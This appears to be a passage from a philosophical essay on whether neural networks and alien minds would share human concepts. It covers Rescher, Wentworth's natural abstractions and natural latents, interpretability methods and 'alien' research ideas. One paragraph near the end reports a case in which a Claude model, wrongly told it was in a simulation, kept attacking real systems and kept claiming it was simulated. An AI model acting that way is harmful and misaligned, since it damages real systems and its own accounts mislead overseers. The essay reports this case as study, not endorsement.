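Rescher thinks a civilization's science depends on its senses, interests and surroundings. A network's data roughly correspond to both senses and surroundings, since they are all the input it receives. Its training objective roughly corresponds to interests, and its architecture is something like a body. Changing any of these can change the network's concepts. For example, the orbit networks learned Kepler's ellipse instead of Newton's force when they were given a longer memory.

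Some networks already process sensory data stranger than that of Rescher's porpoises. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) mention electronic noses, which record a smell as the changing responses of several gas sensors, and artificial fingertips, which record touch as images of a surface deforming. Networks trained on such data might well sort smells and textures into categories that humans have no words for.

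They also mention a map of odours, learned by a neural network, that predicts how the smell receptors, nerve cells and behaviour of distantly related animals respond to different molecules. Because the map preserves which smells seem alike, this apparent convergence may show that animals have similar senses of smell more than that the network independently arrived at the same one.

Neural networks differ from Rescher's civilizations in two ways. Rescher thinks nobody can separate nature's contribution to a science from the inquirers', but researchers can at least partly do this with networks by keeping the data fixed and changing the architecture. His civilizations also grow apart because each answer leads to the next question, whereas an ordinary network has the same objective throughout training.

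AI research agents are closer to Rescher's inquirers. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, describes teams of agents that form hypotheses, design experiments and criticise one another's work after a human sets the objective. If such teams worked for years on their own questions, their interests could diverge from ours in the way Rescher describes. For now, they start from human science and usually from a human's question.

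### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Minsky expected minds to find the same simple ideas because there are so few simple ideas to find. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth expects something similar of concepts, which he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides it into two parts. The first is that, for most systems, a short summary contains everything that matters far away from the system. The second is that a wide variety of minds will learn to use approximately the same summaries, and that these are the ordinary concepts humans use.

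*Natural Abstractions*, by Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, illustrates the idea with a mouse running away from a cat. The exact movement of each hair on the cat has no effect that the mouse could predict, because random disturbances soon overwhelm it. The cat's position and direction have predictable effects that would matter to almost any creature nearby, whatever it wanted, so almost any creature there has a reason to track them.

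Wentworth expects agreement for a different reason than Minsky, based on how information gets lost as it spreads through the world, but both arguments depend on there being gaps between good ideas. Jenner and colleagues use the example of a rotating gear. One mind might track its speed, another its temperature, a third only the sum of its speed and a tenth of its temperature, a fourth the speed plus a ninth, and so on without end. If all of these were equally useful, two minds would hardly ever have exactly the same concept. Wentworth claims that the useful summaries are more like separate points than a continuous range.

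His evidence, given in the discussion of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, is that people can learn a word from a few examples. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to divide a hundred animals into two groups. Each example of an animal the word does or doesn't cover can rule out at most half of the remaining groupings on average, so someone who considered every grouping plausible would need to hear about every animal. If only about a thousand were plausible at the start, ten well-chosen examples would be enough. People evidently do start with a small set of plausible groupings. This shows that humans share such a set, but not whether it comes from the world or from the human brain.

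### When translation is guaranteed

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) turn part of the hypothesis into a theorem. They consider two minds, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but may use different hidden variables to explain what they see. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is.

A simple case shows how the theorem works. A factory packs the left glove of each pair in one box and the right glove in another. The two gloves are always the same colour, and each box also has its own random serial number. Alice explains the connection between the boxes by the colour, which meets two conditions:

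- **Mediation:** once you know the colour, opening one box gives you no further information about the other.
- **Redundancy:** you can find out the colour from either box alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Bob might use a different variable, such as a code that combines the colour with the left box's serial number. Wentworth and Lorell assume only that his variable meets the first condition, which means that the boxes are independent given its value. If some value left open whether the gloves were red or blue, the left glove would sometimes be red while the right one was blue. The factory never packs such a pair, so Bob's variable must determine the colour.

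Alice gets this guarantee only if her variable is redundant. Bob can use the entire contents of the left box as his variable, since they also meet the first condition. Alice's variable must then be a function of the left box alone and, by the same reasoning, of the right box alone.

Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell prove a version that allows for this. Their main example is the temperature of a gas in a closed container. Any reasonably large portion of the gas gives almost the same temperature, and once you know it, you can learn hardly anything more about one portion from another far away. If extraterrestrials predict such portions of gas as well as we do, and explain the connection between them, their explanation must contain what we call temperature, at least approximately. This result is an advance because defenders of convergence usually have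 to appeal to examples or to plausibility.

Natural latents don't always exist, though. Two fair coins that match 90 per cent of the time have no exact natural latent, because neither coin settles any fact that the other also settles. Alice and Bob must also agree on what they are observing and how to divide it into parts. Even if Bob's variable determines the temperature, the formula might be so complicated that no human could find it in a lifetime.

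The theorem is also least useful for microscope AI, because it assumes that both minds make the same predictions, and the doctors want to look inside the network because it predicts the disease better than they do. We therefore have more reason to expect a more advanced mind to have our concept of temperature than to expect that we already have the concepts that make it more advanced.

### Sailors, snow and networks that disagree

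One critic in the same discussion accepts that useful abstractions exist but doubts that they are unique. Different cultures, and even different schools within a science, summarise the same things differently. Another critic cites traditional Polynesian navigators, who imagine a third island off to the side of their route and follow its changing position against the stars. Some anthropologists took this island for an emergency refuge, although the navigators sometimes used one that didn't exist. The navigators found it extremely hard to see what a modern chart represented.

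Both methods get a boat to the same place, so navigators using either one must keep track of roughly how far it has gone. The anthropologists eventually worked out their mistake. The example shows that people with the same brains and the same ocean can use concepts that outsiders find very hard to recognise, but it doesn't show that either side was unable to learn the other's concepts.

Wentworth answers such objections by allowing that minds may use different natural abstractions. People on a tropical island, for example, may have no concept of snow. He claims only that if they had one, it wouldn't be slightly different from ours. This concession makes the hypothesis easier to defend but weakens it as a reason to expect shared science, since two civilizations could each use only natural abstractions and have few in common.

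Some concepts also seem less likely to be natural than others. One commenter thinks "tree" is more likely to be a natural concept than "justice", which probably depends on human social instincts and their long evolutionary history. If concepts like justice aren't natural, that would be less of a problem for physicists than for people who want AI systems to share human values.

The evidence on whether neural networks develop alike is mixed. Jenner and colleagues report that different image-recognition networks often develop similar internal circuits, but versions of the language model BERT from separate training runs handled new tasks differently. In another experiment, networks trained to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the rotations of a shape, learned different representations in different orders, even when they had the same architecture and saw the data in the same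 order. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that only the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on the theory of natural abstractions.

### Which feature should we look for?

Researchers who look inside a neural network face a version of Kukla's selection problem, because they don't know in advance which of its features matter. Even a network of 20 on-off units has 1,048,576 possible states, and the number of ways to divide those states into two groups has more than 300,000 digits. Almost all of these divisions are irrelevant to how the network works, and researchers have to find the few that matter.

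Most researchers begin with a concept they already have. For example, they collect true and false statements and look for a pattern of network activity that separates them. Networks could represent the world in an enormous number of ways, yet researchers keep finding familiar concepts inside them. Pierucci and colleagues compare this puzzle with Fermi's question about why we see no aliens, and they think the way researchers search explains it. Researchers may find familiar concepts because networks mostly use them, or because those are the concepts they mainly look for. Even methods that start without labels often count as successful only if a human can label the results afterwards.

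Pierucci and colleagues suggest starting from the network instead. Researchers would first look for a pattern that recurs in many situations, then strengthen or suppress it and check whether the network's behaviour changes in the same way each time. They would ask what the pattern means only after these tests. The order matters because a pattern can accompany a familiar concept while having little effect on what the network does.

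The selection problem is much easier for AI researchers than for astronomers, because researchers can change one part of a network's internal activity and see what happens. Kukla's receivers, trying to interpret a list of boiling points, couldn't do this with the sender's mind. In language models, for example, researchers have found a direction of activity that makes the models refuse more requests when it is added and fewer when it is removed. The experiment would have worked just as well if nobody had a word for refusal, and the results would have given a strong hint about what the direction was for.

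Pierucci and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that some distinctions can't be described. There are only as many finite descriptions as there are whole numbers. If a network's states formed a continuous range, there would be more ways to divide them than there are descriptions, so some divisions would have no description. The argument is correct, though it isn't specific to networks and applies equally to the positions of a pebble. But real networks have a finite number of states, so every division has some description, however long. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that only experiments can show whether a trained network uses anything humans can't describe.

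### Ideas nobody has had and ideas nobody could have

Two papers from 2026 use the word "alien" for very different things. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues use it for ideas that make sense but that no existing group of researchers is likely to propose. Pierucci and colleagues use it for distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept.

Artiles and colleagues used a language model to break 16,068 papers about language models into short descriptions of methods, then grouped similar descriptions into 273 "idea atoms". One network learned which atoms fit together in a paper. Another learned from the work of 39,791 authors which combinations some community was well placed to think of. The researchers scored all 3,353,896 possible sets of three atoms and kept the 300 that best combined a high score for fitting together with a low score for being easy to think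 of. Claude then turned each set into a short proposal.

By a standard measure of variety, the 300 sets were as varied as about 225 completely different ideas. When Claude chose 300 sets in separate attempts, the figure was only 57, but it rose to 198 when Claude could see its whole list. Ten human raters gave the alien ideas the same average quality score as Claude's, but they saw only ten ideas from each method.

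The researchers also rebuilt the system from papers published before 2025 and compared its top 10,000 combinations with those that appeared in 2025 papers.

| Weight given to being hard to think of | 2025 combinations found | Entirely new ones among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 762 | 29 |
| 40 per cent | 453 | 40 |
| 60 per cent | 31 | 16 |
| Expected by chance | 21 | 12 |

A combination counted as entirely new if its three atoms had never appeared together in an earlier paper. When the system gave no weight to how hard a combination was to think of, it was very good at predicting what researchers would do anyway. With a moderate weight, it found more than three times as many new combinations as chance would. But the system produced the 300 proposals at a weight of 70 per cent, and its advantage over chance was already small at 60 per cent. Artiles and colleagues reply that ideas nobody is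 ready for may take longer than a year to appear. This is reasonable, but it means that the best evidence is not yet available.

Every atom in these ideas came from a human paper, and Artiles and colleagues say that their system can only recombine existing concepts. Whatever their quality, the ideas are therefore not alien in a way that should raise doubts about translation. Rescher would say that they differ from human ideas in orientation, not in concepts.

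Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature in a network that responds to a deceptive promise, a piece of music that seems about to end but doesn't, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. A human might say that all of these overturn an expectation, but the network might be grouping them by something more precise, for which "overturned expectation" is only a rough translation. The paper offers a way to search for such features but no confirmed case, since this example and the others in its catalogue are hypothetical.

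Their definition also doesn't distinguish concepts that humans lack from concepts that humans couldn't have. Galen had no adequate concept of bacteria, but he could probably have learned one. Researchers could test whether people can learn the concept behind a strange feature by showing them many cases that activate it and many that don't, then asking them to sort new ones. Anyone who sorted the new cases as the network did would have learned the concept, even without a name for it. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves began this kind of work.

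The test can give a clear yes but not a clear no, because people who fail may only need more or better examples, or an explanation that no teacher has thought of yet. Davidson would add that once we can say which inputs activate a feature and what it makes the network do, we have already begun to interpret it. Pierucci and colleagues would probably accept this, since they hope to go from locating such features to partly translating them and, where possible, understanding them.

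A neural network is in some ways easier to learn from than any civilization we could reach only by radio. Researchers can get as many examples from it as they like and check a learner's answers immediately. But nobody designed it to teach, so it won't select examples that help a beginner, and researchers who don't yet understand a concept may not know which ones to select either.

### Why agreement with a language model proves little

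In *Imagining the Alien*, the astronomer Djorgovski (2025) suggests that AI may in effect be an alien intelligence that we have made ourselves. It uses different materials and principles from a brain and develops about a million times faster than living things evolve. Djorgovski also describes how people have repeatedly imagined extraterrestrials as versions of themselves. The radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi thought Martians were sending him the letter M in Morse code, though the frequencies involved can't pass through the Earth's upper atmosphere. Djorgovski hopes AI may teach us what to look for in space.

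A mind made of different materials won't necessarily have different concepts, and language models have learned from human writing, including our stories about human-like Martians. If we asked one to imagine an alien, we should expect it to draw heavily on the aliens people have already imagined. Astronomers would do better to follow Djorgovski's suggestion and use machine learning to search huge sky surveys for anything unusual, without first deciding what an alien signal looks like.

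The biggest difference between a language model and an extraterrestrial is that the model has learned from human text. Suppose you think a concept is equally likely to be universal, meaning that every intelligence would reach it, or peculiar to humans. A language model will almost certainly pick it up either way, with a chance of, say, 99 per cent if it is universal and 95 per cent if it is peculiar to humans. Finding the concept in the model should then raise your confidence that it is universal from 50 per cent to only 51. For a network that has never encountered human words or labels, the chances might be 90 and 30 per cent, and finding the concept there should raise your confidence to 75 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why the pendulum videos are better evidence than a conversation with a chatbot.

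For the same reason, a disagreement would be more informative. If a language model kept using a concept that humans lack, even though it learned mostly from human writing, that would strongly suggest that our concepts are not the only useful ones.

Agreement between different AI systems has a similar weakness, because one civilization built them all. Their makers share textbooks, computer chips and much of their training data. When Artiles and colleagues had Claude and Gemini each pick 300 sets of three atoms in separate attempts, about 5 per cent of all the distinct sets picked were chosen by both models. Two random selections of that size would have less than a 3 per cent chance of sharing even one set. The overlap may simply reflect fashions in the papers that both models were trained on.

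Some researchers have proposed that large neural networks are converging on a single representation of reality, even when some learn from text and others from pictures. Pierucci and colleagues report that a later analysis found much weaker evidence for this after correcting for the size of the networks, although the networks still tended to treat the same things as most alike. Even if their representations matched completely, the networks might have converged on a human view of the world, because humans wrote the text and took the photographs. They could also have converged on a distinction that no human understands.

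In other respects, AI systems are much easier to study than extraterrestrials would be. Researchers can examine their internals, rerun them with one thing changed, and ask them what they are doing, although the answers aren't always reliable. In 2026 Anthropic investigated cases in which evaluators had told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, when a mistake had connected them to real systems. According to Pierucci and colleagues, one model kept writing that it was in a simulation despite substantial evidence that it wasn't, and making it clearer that it wasn't in one didn't reliably stop its attacks. Anthropic warned against inferring what the model believed from what it wrote. Someone who could only exchange messages with an extraterrestrial would have no other evidence to check its words against.

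In *Alien Truth*, Graham (2022) proposes using AI to find out which principles intelligence requires, which is a better use for it than looking for agreement. He expects any intelligent beings to share the truths of mathematics and physics, and probably some general principles, such as Occam's razor (the preference for simpler explanations) and the idea that a controlled experiment should increase our confidence in a hypothesis that passes it. He suggests that we might one day find it impossible to build anything intelligent that doesn't use Occam's razor, or even prove that it is impossible.

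If AI systems couldn't learn without Occam's razor, a preference for simplicity, that would tell us more than if they merely reached the same conclusions as humans, because it would concern what a mind needs in order to learn. But engineers often build this preference into their networks, so its presence there doesn't show that learning requires it. To test that, they would have to try hard to build systems that learn without it. Even if every attempt failed, the reason might be that humans know only a few ways to build a mind. A proof that learning requires the preference would avoid that problem, provided that its definition of intelligence didn't already include the preference.

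AI systems also found proofs in 2026 that mathematicians had sought for decades. Pierucci and colleagues mention an OpenAI model that disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and a team of about ten thousand OpenAI agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations for flowing fluids always have smooth solutions. Mathematicians checked and analysed the first proof. OpenAI released the second with a version in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Such a check shows that the conclusion follows from axioms and definitions that people can read, but not that the agents think about fluids as a physicist does, or that any human understands why the proof works. Someone could confirm each line and still miss the idea, like Nagel's nine-year-old working through Maxwell's equations. The proofs are also weak evidence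 that other minds would arrive at our mathematics, because these systems had learned it from us and were answering questions that humans had asked. A system that came up with the same definitions without ever having seen human mathematics would be much better evidence.
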